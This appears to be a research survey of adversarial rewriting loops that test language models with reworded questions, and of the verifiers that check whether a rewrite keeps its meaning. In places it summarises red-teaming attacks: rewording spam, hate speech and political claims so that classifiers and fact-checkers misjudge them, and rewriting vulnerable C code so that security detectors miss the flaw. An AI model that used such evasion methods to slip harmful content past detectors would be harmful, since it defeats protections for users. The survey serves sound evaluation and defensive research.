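When a model fails a rewritten question, the added detail is not always the cause. In another question, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price, for a total of $64. The rewrite adds a $10 vase and an instruction to ignore it. Four models failed this version, but only Llama 3 added the price of the vase. Gemma 2 left out the discount, and the smallest Llama model got the arithmetic wrong. The DeepSeek model misread "every second glass", a phrase from the original question, and applied the discount again to each successive glass.

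### Making a question harder without changing it

A question can be hard because of what it asks or how it is worded. A rewriter that has to keep the meaning can change only the wording, but many of the surest ways to make a question harder change what it asks, such as adding a step to the calculation (as the discount did in Marie's second round), leaving out a fact or tightening a condition.

If the rewriter makes a question ambiguous, the question may have two correct answers, so a target model that chooses the unexpected reading has not necessarily made a mistake. Yet even at the most cautious level, *Dive into Ambiguity* instructs the rewriter to "introduce ambiguity and mild indirection while preserving intent".

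This may have happened in one of MASTER's examples. In the original question, John looks after ten dogs, and each takes half an hour a day, which makes 35 hours a week. In the rewrite, he spends half an hour each day "walking and attending to the needs of each dog". The target treated this as half an hour for all the dogs and answered 3.5. Hou and colleagues count this as a failure to follow the new sentence structure, but a person could read the sentence the same way.

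Some systems try to control the conflict with a penalty. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* describes a rewriter that may use ambiguity, new sentence structures and subtle hints. Its reward is

R = S − λ(1 − E)

where S is the number of signs of hallucination in the target's answer, from 0 to 5, and E is 1 if a judge considers the two questions equivalent and 0 if not. If λ is greater than 5, every rewrite that the judge accepts scores higher than every rewrite that it rejects. The rewriter still gains from a changed question if the judge misses the change.

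Wang, Huang and colleagues instead repair rewrites whose meaning has drifted. They give a model the original and the rewrite, and it has to restore the meaning while keeping the new style. Compared with a search that had no useful guidance, steering the search towards a chosen wrong answer raised its success rate in finding mistakes by GPT-4.1 from 18.0% to 27.3%. The steered search also needed more repairs, which raised the share of extra model calls for repair from 0.98% to 2.24%.

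Without a check on meaning, most apparent failures can be false. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of DistilBERT, a small language model, on short film reviews. A method that removed words directly seemed to make the model fail on 17.57% of attempts, but the rate fell to 1.71% after a check on meaning.

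## What the verifier checks and how it decides

A verifier needs a criterion for when two questions have the same meaning and a procedure for applying it. With a loose criterion, it approves altered questions even if it applies the criterion carefully. It can also approve them under a strict criterion if it overlooks a changed word. MASTER's criterion is only that the "core meaning" stays the same, and it doesn't define that term. SECA uses a list of five conditions, and some of the rewrites that MASTER accepted do not meet them.

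### From similarity to equivalence

The loosest criterion is high similarity, usually measured as the cosine similarity of two embeddings. This score reflects the whole text, but changing one character can change the answer, as when 24 = 2p becomes 24 = 3p. Liang and colleagues reject the criterion because of such edits. Raising the threshold does not help, because an embedding model will probably score the altered equation higher than a valid rewording about doubling p, so any threshold that passes the valid version would also pass the altered one.

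Other altered questions also stay close to the original. One of Liang and colleagues' examples asks for the value of 2p in the equation 24 = 2p, so the answer is 24 rather than 12. Another describes 24 as the result of squaring p and doubling it, so 12 is the value of p² rather than p.

A second criterion, the same correct answer, excludes all these examples and keeps the answer key valid. But different questions can share an answer, as 24 = 2p and 36 = 3p do. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, estimated how often this happens. They changed one number in each of a set of grade-school maths problems, usually by adding 1 or 2, and had Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash solve both versions. The answer stayed the same for around 10% of the changed problems, so a verifier that compared only answers would approve them. The criterion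 is even weaker for multiple-choice questions, because two unrelated four-option questions have the same correct letter about a quarter of the time.

Mutual entailment is a stricter test. It requires each text to entail the other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. "All four lamps are broken" entails "some of the lamps are broken", but the second doesn't entail the first, so the two are not equivalent. A question is neither true nor false, so the verifier has to apply the test to the facts the question gives and to what would answer it.

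This criterion is stricter when the reader may use less background knowledge. With ordinary algebra, 24 = 2p and 36 = 3p entail each other, since both are true exactly when p is 12. Without any arithmetic, even "doubling p gives 24" might not follow from 24 = 2p. A verifier for maths questions needs a rule between these extremes.

SECA's checker approves a rewrite only if it meets all five of these conditions:

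1. The original and the rewrite entail each other.
2. The rewrite adds nothing that is not in the original or its answer options.
3. The rewrite leaves out no key information.
4. The original meaning is intact.
5. The correct answer is the same.

The conditions overlap. If two texts entail each other from their wording alone, neither can contain a fact that the other lacks, so the bans on adding and omitting information mostly restate the first condition. Condition 4 is circular because it requires the meaning to be kept, which is what the other conditions are meant to define. The repetition is still useful because "entail" is a technical term that leaves room for background knowledge, while a ban on added information gives the checker something specific to look for.

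### Two rewrites that MASTER accepted

Hou and colleagues report a programming question about the value of `x << 3` when x is 1. The rewrite added a note on how the operation works in Python, but the answer is still 8.

Whether these two questions entail each other again depends on background knowledge. The note is true of Python, so an experienced programmer would already know it, but nobody could infer it from the original wording alone. The rewrite clearly fails under SECA's ban on added information, however.

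The note also changes what the question tests. The original requires the target to know what `<<` does, but the rewrite explains the operator and leaves only the calculation 1 × 2³. If anything, this makes the question easier. The target's answer of 16 is therefore a real mistake, but the extra text rather than the rewording may have caused it.

The other rewrite is based on a question about a book that Kyle bought for $19.50 at a 25% discount. The original price was $26. In the rewrite, the shop advertised 25% off, but the manager hinted that there might have been further discounts. The question asks for the price before any discounts, "assuming only the advertised discount was used". The question would have no definite answer without that assumption, which keeps the answer at $26.

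This rewrite fails the entailment test in both directions. The original does not mention a hint, and the rewrite turns the 25% discount from a fact into an assumption. It also breaks SECA's ban on added information. The target took 25% off $19.50 and answered $14.63, which is wrong for both versions because the price before the discount must be higher than the price after it.

Some of MASTER's failures meet even the strictest criterion. In one question, 20% of a class of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The rewrite replaces "the remaining" with a phrase about those who did not choose contemporary dance and adds no new facts. The correct share for hip-hop is still 60%, but the target calculated 25% of all 20 students instead of the remaining 16.

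The table applies the criteria to these examples. The entries for similarity are estimates based on the wording.

| Rewrite | High similarity | Same answer | Mutual entailment | SECA's five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 = 2p becomes 24 = 3p | Yes | No | No | No |
| 24 = 2p becomes 36 = 3p | Yes | Yes | Yes, if algebra is allowed | No |
| Python question with an added note | Probably | Yes | Only with knowledge of Python | No |
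| Book with a hint of more discounts | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| Dance class in other words | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hou and colleagues also had human annotators check whether some of MASTER's rewrites kept the core meaning and the answer. Those were the only criteria, so a rewrite the annotators approved might not meet SECA's conditions.

### The case for and against irrelevant details

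The main argument for allowing irrelevant details is that people include them. Someone who asks for help with a bill may mention an item they returned, and a useful model has to recognise that the item does not affect the total. The correct answer stays the same, so a wrong answer is a real mistake. Hou and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models did much worse on grade-school maths problems after researchers added irrelevant context, a weakness that a test without such details cannot detect.

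The main argument against rewrites that add detail is that a model may fail because of the added detail rather than the new wording, which makes the results harder to interpret. People may also make more mistakes on these questions, and MASTER has no human scores on them for comparison.

It can also be hard to tell whether a detail is irrelevant. In one of MASTER's rewrites, the task is to find the combined weight of a runner and her coach, "if we also account for" training gear that weighs less than a pound and "can be ignored". The target counted the gear as half a pound, while the answer key leaves it out, but the question contains instructions both to count it and to ignore it. In the book question, the hint of further discounts is irrelevant only because of the final clause. If extra details are allowed rather than banned, the verifier has to work out the effect of each one instead of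 just detecting it.

Both rules can produce a fair test. A tester needs a ban like SECA's to find out whether a target depends on the original wording, but needs to allow extra details to find out how well it handles realistic clutter. Rewrites with extra details are best kept in a separate set, so that the two kinds of failure are not combined in one rate.

### Asking a model for a verdict or a score

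The simplest procedure is to ask a language model whether the original and reworded questions are equivalent. SECA's checker returns a 1 or a 0 with no explanation, while MASTER's verifier writes out its comparison, so a person can check it.

A model can compare texts that share few words, and it can catch changes that a simple formula would miss. In the question about Kylar's glasses, for example, every second glass costs 60% of the full price. If a rewriter changed this to 60% off, the total for 16 glasses would fall from $64 to $56. A model that reads both versions carefully should notice this small change.

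A weakness of this procedure is that the model has to interpret the criterion as well as apply it. SECA's third condition forbids leaving out "key" information, and the checker decides what is key. The word "wild" disappeared in the chain of rewrites about the origin of maize. SECA keeps only rewrites that pass its checker, so the checker apparently did not count that word as key. A single 0 or 1 also doesn't show which condition a rewrite failed, while a separate verdict on each condition would.

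The verifier can instead give each rewrite a score, such as 1 to 5, and the tester sets the minimum score to pass. Sayeedi and colleagues' verifier for programming problems gives a faithfulness score of this kind. Raising the minimum normally leads to fewer false approvals and more false rejections, so the tester can choose which kind of error to reduce.

A single score can combine faults that differ greatly in importance. One wrong number in a long problem may lower a rewrite's score by only one point, the same as a few harmless changes of style, even though the wrong number invalidates the recorded answer. SECA's rule avoids this problem because a rewrite that breaks any condition fails, however well it meets the others.

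### Combining embeddings with a model's judgment

Some systems use similarity scores as an additional filter. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, reworded short political claims to make automated fact-checkers misjudge them. A rewrite had to pass four checks:

- a cosine similarity of at least 0.61 between embeddings of the two whole texts, produced by a model called MPNet
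- a BERTScore of at least 0.77, which measures how closely the individual words of each text match words in the other, taking their context into account
- a yes-or-no judgment by GPT-4o on whether the central claim was unchanged
- a judgment by the smaller GPT-4o-mini on whether the text was grammatical and readable

GPT-4o also wrote the rewrites, so it might have been too lenient in judging them. Bethany and colleagues included the two similarity scores partly to guard against this, since they come from different kinds of model.

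If GPT-4o wrongly approves a rewrite that strays far from the original, the extra scores can still catch it. They offer little protection against a small edit that changes the claim. If "often" becomes "always", most of the text still matches, so both scores will probably stay above their thresholds, leaving only GPT-4o's judgment to catch the change.

The rewrites that fooled the fact-checkers suggest that such changes may have got through. They used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the original claims did and were 28% to 54% longer on average. Their average BERTScores, between 0.84 and 0.86, were still well above the threshold. Bethany and colleagues call these changes stylistic, but "the law might raise taxes" does not entail "the law raises taxes", and a fact-checker could reasonably give the two claims different verdicts. The word counts do not show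 how many rewrites weakened the central claim in this way.

Bethany and colleagues used human judgments to set the thresholds, aiming to keep false approvals low. Three annotators assessed 200 pairs of original and reworded claims, chosen to cover the range of both similarity scores. The pairs did not come from the attack, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. The attack searches for rewrites that fool a fact-checker, so it may produce kinds of change that were rare among the 200 pairs.

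A threshold from one study cannot simply be used in another. Embedding models spread their scores differently, so the gap between the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues required for whole texts and the 0.61 used with MPNet does not measure how much stricter their check was. Replacing a few words also changes a text much less than rewriting the whole sentence, so a high threshold that suits word substitution could reject most valid paraphrases.

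### Checking fluency separately

A rewrite can keep its meaning and still be something no one would write. Liang and colleagues give the example of the original equation question followed by the string `with@Now"!`. The question may still count as equivalent because a reader can ignore the string, but a test of realistic wording should exclude it.

They measure fluency with perplexity, which shows how hard a language model finds it to predict each token of a text from the ones before it:

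PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to each one. A perplexity of 60 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely tokens. Liang and colleagues used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and counted only the amount above 60 as an error.

SECA's search treats anything the rewriter produces as fluent and does not check it. Liang and colleagues measured perplexity afterwards, but over all the prompts joined together, so one garbled rewrite could go unnoticed. By this measure, SECA's rewrites had average errors of 0.33 to 1.06 on three target models, about the same as or lower than the original questions' 1.08. GCG, an older attack that adds strings of tokens to a prompt, had errors of 308 to 1,255.

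A perplexity check catches nonsense but not changes in meaning, since 24 = 3p is as fluent as 24 = 2p. It can also penalise ordinary human writing. Bethany and colleagues found an average perplexity of 207 for the original political claims and 73 to 111 for the successful rewrites. Machine-written text tends to have lower perplexity because it is more predictable to a language model. The two studies may have used different models to calculate perplexity, but the comparison suggests that a fixed limit could reject natural human sentences.

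Having a model such as GPT-4o-mini judge grammar and readability directly avoids this problem. A separate fluency check may also be less necessary than it seems, since SECA's equivalence checker rejected 96% to 98% of GCG's prompts without one.

### Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion

For maths questions, a program can compare the numbers in the original and the paraphrase. When Liu and colleagues had Gemini paraphrase problems, they told it to keep every number exactly as written. A program then checked that each number appeared as many times in the paraphrase as in the original. If the check failed, Gemini had to try again.

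This check takes almost no compute. It would have caught Marie's second pizza order, where the water and the discount added new numbers. It would also catch the change from 2p to 3p, if the program recognises a number next to a letter. But it misses any change made in words. The change from "60% of the price" to "60% off the price" would pass, and so would the book question, because the hint of further discounts contains no numbers.

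Number matching also rejects some rewrites that preserve the meaning. "If doubling the value of p results in 24" fails because it no longer contains the number 2. In the question about John's dogs, the rewriter changed ".5 hours" to "half an hour" and added that a week has 7 days. Neither change affects the calculation, but the numbers no longer match. A program could convert number words into digits, but it would also have to recognise expressions such as "doubling". The check therefore works best when the rewriter has instructions to keep the numbers as written, which rules out some natural rewordings.

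The verifier can also solve both versions and compare the answers. Liu and colleagues tested their changed problems this way. Depending on the language and question set, Gemini gave the same answer to both versions for 4% to 16% of problems with a changed number and 87% to 100% of paraphrased problems. For English paraphrases, the range was 94% to 97%.

Comparing answers therefore catches most changes to a single number, but it can reject valid paraphrases. A mismatch may mean the paraphrase changed the problem, or only that Gemini made a mistake. The method needs a solver that is reliable on the test questions, and such a solver is harder to find as the questions get more difficult. The solver may also have the same weaknesses as the target. If a valid rewrite leads both to a wrong answer, it would look like a changed question, and the loop would discard a real failure by the target.

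A tester can check rewritten code more directly, by running it. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite C and C++ code containing known security flaws so that automated detectors would miss them. During the search for such rewrites, a parser checked whether each one followed the language's grammar. This catches errors such as missing brackets, but grammatical code can still behave differently from the original.

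Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they can detect changes in behaviour. The main datasets had no unit tests, so Jung and colleagues applied their rewriting rules to 160 C++ problems that came with them and ran the tests after one to four successive rewrites.

| Rewriting steps | Programs that compiled | Programs that passed the tests |
|---:|---:|---:|
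| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 157 | 147 |
| 3 | 152 | 145 |
| 4 | 153 | 149 |

After two steps, ten programs compiled but failed their tests, so all ten would have passed a check on grammar or compilation alone. The researchers examined the failures by hand and found that renaming variables could create ambiguity and that changing data types could alter how a program worked. Their main attacks used four steps and had no tests to catch such changes.

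Two programs can pass the same tests and still differ on inputs that the tests leave out. For this attack, the security flaw also has to survive the rewrite, and ordinary tests may never trigger it. Tests also don't check how a human would understand the code. One of the rules renames a variable from `file` to `secure_file`, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged but suggests a protection that does not exist. This change is acceptable if equivalence means identical behaviour, but it may violate SECA's ban on added information.

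### Disagreement between annotators

Whatever the procedure, researchers usually measure its accuracy against human judgments. Those judgments also vary. For the 200 pairs of political claims, Bethany and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.610 on whether the meaning was the same. Like Cohen's kappa, this measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance, but it can cover three or more people:

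κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A score of 0.610 means that agreement was 61% of the way from chance to full agreement.

The amount of disagreement implied by a kappa of 0.610 depends on how often the annotators called claims equivalent. If they did so for half of the claims, two annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance, and this kappa would mean they agreed on about 80% of the claims. All three would agree on about 71% and split two against one on the other 29%.

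This limits how often any verifier can agree with the individual annotators. On a split case, any verdict disagrees with at least one of the three. Under the same assumption, a verifier that always sided with the majority would agree with individual annotators about 90% of the time on average, and no verifier could do better. It would score 100% against the majority vote, but that score would not show that many of the "correct" answers were disputed.

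SECA's two annotators also differed. One accepted 77% of the rewrites that the checker had passed and the other accepted 68%, so they must have disagreed on at least about 9% of them. The same checker verdicts therefore look more accurate when compared with the first annotator's judgments than with the second's.

The limit depends on the criterion and the material. Bethany and colleagues' annotators agreed perfectly on whether the texts were coherent, with a kappa of 1.0. Some disagreements about meaning probably come from an unclear rule rather than careless reading. For example, two people may both see the added note in the Python question and disagree only about whether a verifier should allow it. A rule banning additions would settle this case, but not whether "ancient" is an adequate substitute for "wild".

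Testers can reduce the effect of these disputes by reporting how many failures all the annotators accepted and how many only a majority did. If the conclusion holds for the unanimous cases alone, it does not depend on how the disputed cases were judged.

### A cheap rewriter and a stronger verifier

A more capable verifier usually costs more per call. SECA limits this cost by using a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, as the rewriter and the stronger GPT-4.1-Mini as the checker. In each round, the rewriter produces three new versions of each of three current candidates, for a total of 270 rewrites per question over the maximum of 30 rounds.

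The checker reads only the rewrites that make the chosen wrong answer more probable than the best approved rewrite so far does. If one in ten did, the checker would read 27 rewrites instead of 270. Liang and colleagues describe the actual share as small but do not give a figure. They accept that a lightweight rewriter may make more mistakes and rely on the stronger checker to remove them.

The checker also compares each promising rewrite with the original question rather than with the version it came from, because small edits that each look harmless can add up to a large change.

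The saving has a drawback. A rewrite can look promising precisely because its meaning has changed. In one of SECA's examples, the answer options for 24 = 2p are 4, 8, 12 and 24, and the search tries to make the target choose 8. If the rewriter changes the equation to 24 = 3p, 8 becomes the correct answer, so a capable target gives it a high probability. The altered question is then sent to the checker, while many harmless rewordings never are. The checker therefore probably sees a higher share of changed questions than the rewriter produces, and needs to be more accurate than it would for a random sample.

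This method also needs the probabilities the target assigns to its possible answers. MASTER needs only the text of the answer, so it can test models whose probabilities are unavailable, but it calls its verifier for every rewrite.

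## How often verifiers approve a changed meaning

A tester can measure a verifier's false approval rate by planting changes of meaning in texts and counting how many the verifier approves. Aliaksei Kaliutau did this in late November 2026 for *Same Change, Different Meaning*, with four language models as judges. The models compared passages of prose rather than test questions, but a verifier in a loop has the same task.

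### One planted change in each of 80 passages

Kaliutau took 80 short passages from a public collection of model-written text and changed one expression in each. In 40 passages, the change affected what was possible or necessary, like the difference between "may persist" and "will persist". In 29, it affected frequency or quantity, as when "some streams" became "all streams". The other 11 changes affected precision. In one, the water content of a mineral went from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent would fit the original claim but contradict the edited one.

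The judges assessed each changed passage under three conditions:

- **Bare:** the planted change is the only difference from the source.
- **Rewrite:** Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, rewords every other sentence but keeps the changed sentence word for word.
- **Checklist:** the passage is the same as in the rewrite condition, but the judge also receives a list of things to check.

Outside the changed sentence, the reworded text shared few word sequences with the source, with a median overlap of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge's checklist covered factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility versus necessity, frequency, scope and causes. Under it, the judge also had to reject added or dropped claims and changes in certainty "even if the overall topic and gist match".

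Each call also included two controls, one that differed from the source only in its heading and one that denied what the source claimed. Across all conditions, the judges approved 909 of 924 heading controls and rejected every denial. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the passages with a planted change.

| Judge | Bare | Rewrite | Checklist |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
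| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 (0%) | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 (0%) |

The totals vary because 36 of the 960 planned calls returned no usable verdict. Among passages with a verdict in both conditions, false approval rates were higher when the edit was part of a broader rewrite, by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. No judge approved a bare edit but rejected the same edit in the broader rewrite.

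Kaliutau set standards in advance for how many verdicts each comparison needed and how well the judges had to do on the controls. Only three of the eight comparisons met them. The other five had verdicts in both conditions for 70 to 75 passages, just short of the required 76. This weakness is minor because all eight differences would keep their direction even if every missing verdict had gone against them.

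### Noticing a change and approving it anyway

GLM and Qwen rejected nearly every bare edit, so they could detect these changes and did not treat them as acceptable. Where they approved a change after the rewording, they may have failed to detect it among so many other differences, or detected it but given it less weight because the passage as a whole still made the same point.

DeepSeek's verdicts on "often mistake" and "always mistake" fit the second explanation, because it approved the broader rewrite and described the change as minor. With the checklist, it rejected that rewrite, citing changes in frequency and in the scope of the last claim.

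This case may not be typical. Kaliutau searched the judges' written reasons for the original and replacement words, and found both in only 26 of the 166 false approvals in the rewrite condition. Both words appeared in 13 of Qwen's 27 false approvals but in none of Gemma's 61. But the reasons had to be shorter than 35 words, so a judge could have noticed a change without mentioning it.

The checklist specifies what the judge should look for and rules out approving a passage on its gist. Because it addresses both problems, its success does not show which instruction helped more. Testing each instruction separately would show this.

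### What the audit leaves open

The audit used a single rewriter and planted changes, so its figures do not estimate how often a verifier errs in an actual loop. The rewriter also appears to have changed more than its instructions allowed. With the judges' verdicts hidden, a review of 24 rewrites found that the planted change was clear in 22, but that 20 contained another possible change. One rewrite turned a tentative inference about galaxies' surroundings into a definite one. In another, the sentence after the planted "always" gave an exception, which left the meaning of "always" unclear.

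These extra changes make most of the false approvals more striking, since they gave the judges another reason to reject the passage. They also make the checklist's effect harder to interpret, because a judge with the checklist may have rejected some passages because of an extra change while missing the planted one.

The audit also did not test whether the checklist leads judges to reject valid paraphrases. The only valid texts were the heading controls, which kept the original wording, so a judge that rejected every heavily reworded passage would have scored perfectly under the checklist. GLM rejected 8 of 77 heading controls with the checklist and 4 of 78 without it, while the other three judges approved all of theirs. Before using the checklist in a loop, a tester should try it on full paraphrases that people have accepted.

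### Human checks of working loops

In a working loop, nobody knows in advance which rewrites have changed the meaning, so researchers ask people to judge a sample of the verifier's decisions.

Hou and colleagues had three graduate-level annotators check rewrites that MASTER had recorded as failures. By majority vote, the annotators judged a rewrite valid if it kept the core meaning and the correct answer, and if the target model's answer was wrong. Hou and colleagues compared two candidate verifiers, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o-mini, and the reported percentages are consistent with samples of 150 rewrites for each. They chose Qwen for its higher precision, then checked 120 more of its approvals and found that 59 of 60 were valid on GSM8K and 58 of 60 on MATH-500.

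Liang and colleagues compared SECA's checker with two annotators who had at least an undergraduate education in science or engineering and could look things up. This sample included rewrites that the checker had rejected, so it also gives information about the false approval rate. The paper and its appendix do not give the number of pairs, but readers can infer it from the published statistics.

The smallest sample that fits the published figures is 52 pairs, of which the checker approved 31. The first annotator judged 7 of those approvals wrong and the second judged 10 wrong. Both agreed with all 21 rejections. For the first annotator, this gives a precision of 24/31, or 77.4%, and an accuracy of (24 + 21)/52, or 86.5%, as the paper reports. The other published figures, including Cohen's kappa, also match. A sample of 104 pairs with the same proportions would also fit, with the same error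 rates.

| Verifier | Approvals checked | Valid | Precision | False approval rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MASTER, GPT-4o-mini | 150 | 136 | 90.67% | Unknown |
| MASTER, Qwen2.5-32B, first check | 150 | 147 | 98.00% | Unknown |
| MASTER, Qwen2.5-32B, second check | 120 | 117 | 97.5% | Unknown |
| SECA, first annotator | 31 (inferred) | 24 | 77.4% | 7 of 28 (25%) |
| SECA, second annotator | 31 (inferred) | 21 | 67.7% | 10 of 31 (32%) |

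The second check of Qwen is fairer than the first because Hou and colleagues had used the first to choose Qwen. With 120 approvals, the 95% confidence interval for its precision is about 93% to 99%. SECA's false approval rates are much less certain. If the sample did contain 52 pairs, the interval is about 13% to 43% for the first annotator and 19% to 50% for the second.

Hou and colleagues checked only the rewrites that Qwen approved, so they cannot tell how many rewrites with a changed meaning it rejected. The high precision they found therefore does not support their conclusion that Qwen has a low false positive rate. Precision also depends on how often the rewriter changes the meaning.

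Between 54% and 60% of the pairs in SECA's sample had changed in meaning, depending on the annotator. If only 10% had changed and the checker had made errors at the same rates, its precision would have been about 97%, close to Qwen's. The difference in precision between the two loops could therefore come entirely from the share of changed pairs in their samples.

The two checks also applied different standards. MASTER's annotators judged only the core meaning and the answer, whereas SECA's checker had to enforce five conditions. MASTER also took a majority vote of three people, which reduces the effect of any one person's judgment, while SECA's figures compare the checker with one person at a time.

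Liang and colleagues describe the checker's agreement with the annotators as reasonably strong, and note that it never rejected a pair that either annotator considered valid. All its errors were therefore false approvals, which can add false failures to SECA's results. The checker's five conditions are a short checklist, so a checklist does not guarantee a low false approval rate. But these conditions are more general than Kaliutau's, which named specific changes, such as those in frequency and certainty, and SECA's checker also had to answer without giving reasons.

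### Why SECA reports an equivalence error of zero

Despite the annotators' objections, SECA's main results give an equivalence error of 0.00 on all three models in its comparison with GCG, the attack that adds strings of tokens to a prompt. This figure comes from the checker itself. Liang and colleagues define the error for a rewrite x of an original question x₀ as

SEE(x, x₀) = |SE(x, x₀) − 1|

where SE is 1 if the checker considers the questions equivalent and 0 if it does not. An approved rewrite therefore has an error of 0, and a rejected one has an error of 1.

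SECA discards every rewrite that the checker rejects and returns the original question if it finds no suitable rewrite, so whatever it returns has an error of 0. This would be true even if the checker approved every rewrite.

The checker rejected nearly all of GCG's prompts, which is more informative because GCG does not use the checker during its search. But the human check is better evidence of how often SECA preserves the meaning, which comparing the two results does not show.

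*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests whether judges notice when a scientific claim becomes broader or narrower. One model makes the edits and another checks them, but human annotators decide the direction of each change. The paper explains that if a model supplied this label, the test would measure agreement between two models.

### Message fragments that passed as similar

A lenient verifier can miss changes larger than a single word. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, reworded spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news claims so that a language model would no longer classify them as such. They compared Static Deceptor, which gives its rewriter fixed instructions, with Dynamic Deceptor, which writes new instructions for each message. In both, another model scores how similar the rewrite is to the original.

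In one set of experiments, Meta's Llama-3-70B performed every step, including the classification and the similarity check. It gave dissimilar texts a score of 1 or 2 and similar ones 6 or more, with nothing in between. Sultana and colleagues saw this as a sharp division and set the minimum score at 6.

When the researchers read the spam results, however, they found that many of Static Deceptor's successful rewrites were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. The checker had still given these rewrites high scores. The gap in its scores showed that it rarely gave middling ones, but its high scores could still be wrong.

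A check for mutual entailment should catch this error. A spam message that offers a prize and gives a number to call may entail a fragment that mentions only the prize, but the fragment does not entail the message, because the number is missing.

Another set of experiments used GPT-4o for every role and required a similarity score of at least 7. In these experiments, the ranking of the two methods reversed on both spam datasets. The table shows the share of messages for which each method found a rewrite that the classifier mislabeled.

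| Dataset | Llama: Dynamic | Llama: Static | GPT-4o: Dynamic | GPT-4o: Static |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SMS Spam | 63.54% | 73.96% | 51.51% | 25.25% |
| Spam Detection | 61.28% | 75.42% | 47.36% | 44.06% |

Static Deceptor may have lost its lead because a stricter checker kept it from succeeding by shortening messages. But the rewriter and the classifier also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the checker's effect.

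When GPT-4o carried out the Dynamic Deceptor attack against Llama-3-70B, it succeeded on 53.13% of the SMS messages and 47.81% of the other spam. These rates are close to those against GPT-4o, so the change of classifier probably explains little of the drop. The rest could come from the rewriter, the checker or both. Sultana and colleagues do not report the same test for Static Deceptor, which produced many of the truncated messages.

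They recommend GPT-4o as the checker but do not say how many fragments either model approved. They describe other changes that passed the similarity check. Some rewrites of false news claims added invented scenarios, and some rewrites of spam messages replaced a link or phone number with a placeholder. Hateful messages often became less aggressive, so a classifier that no longer flags a softened message has not necessarily made a mistake.

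### Rewriters and verifiers with the same blind spots

A verifier that misreads a sentence in the same way as the rewriter will approve the rewriter's mistake. Many loops run this risk because they use the same model or related models for both jobs. MASTER usually uses Qwen2.5-32B for both, and SECA uses two models from the GPT-4.1 family.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judge models overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. The judges marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own, so they accepted a wrong answer when they had made the same mistake.

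Using another model from the same family may not help much. *CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that switches between languages, compared GPT-5.6-Sol's scores with human ratings. In one comparison, the model overrated its own texts by 0.45 points more than texts from other families, and texts from other GPT models by 0.52 points more. The difference between these figures was too small to distinguish from chance. The test concerned writing quality, so it is only indirect evidence about equivalence checks.

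The planted-change audit gives little support to the explanation that a model is more lenient towards its own writing. Gemma wrote all the rewrites and approved more of the changed passages than any other judge, but it was already the most lenient judge of the bare edits, which it had not written. Rewording raised Gemma's false approvals by about as much as Qwen's and by much less than DeepSeek's, so Gemma seems to have been lenient in general.

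A verifier's quality matters as well as its independence from the rewriter. In MASTER's human checks, GPT-4o-mini had lower precision as a verifier than Qwen, even though Qwen was also the usual rewriter and GPT-4o-mini comes from a different company.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* uses GPT-4.1-mini to write the rewordings and GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini to check them. All three come from OpenAI, so they may still share some weaknesses. A smaller model from Facebook must also find that the original and the reworded question entail each other. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses three separate model families to write the edits, check them and act as the judges under test.

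Even models from different families can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge and found that errors were correlated across both kinds of judge and across vendors. The errors stayed correlated when the researchers used the vendors' more capable models. The researchers list several possible causes, including overly literal reading, similar training and disagreement among the human raters, but could not separate their effects.

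Adding a second verifier helps less if it makes the same errors as the first. Suppose two verifiers each approve 25% of the changed rewrites. If their errors were independent, both would approve only about 6% of them. If they made exactly the same errors, both would approve 25%, and the second verifier would catch nothing the first missed. Real pairs probably fall in between, and a tester can measure the overlap by giving both verifiers the same set of planted changes.

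### Rewrites unlike the validation data

A verifier's error rate can also change with the texts it checks. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests how well judges distinguish correct answers from flawed ones. GPT-4o wrote the original flawed answers, and for 200 items the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new ones using the same questions, correct answers, error types and instructions. GPT-4o rated the errors in the two sets as almost equally subtle, at 3.82 and 3.88. Yet every judge did worse on Claude's set, and accuracy changed by an average of 17.8 points.

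The ranking of the judges was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1.00 in the four reported comparisons. If the same holds for equivalence checks, testing with one rewriter can help someone choose between verifiers, but it cannot predict how many errors the chosen verifier will make with another rewriter. This limit also applies to the planted-change audit, which used Gemma as its only rewriter.

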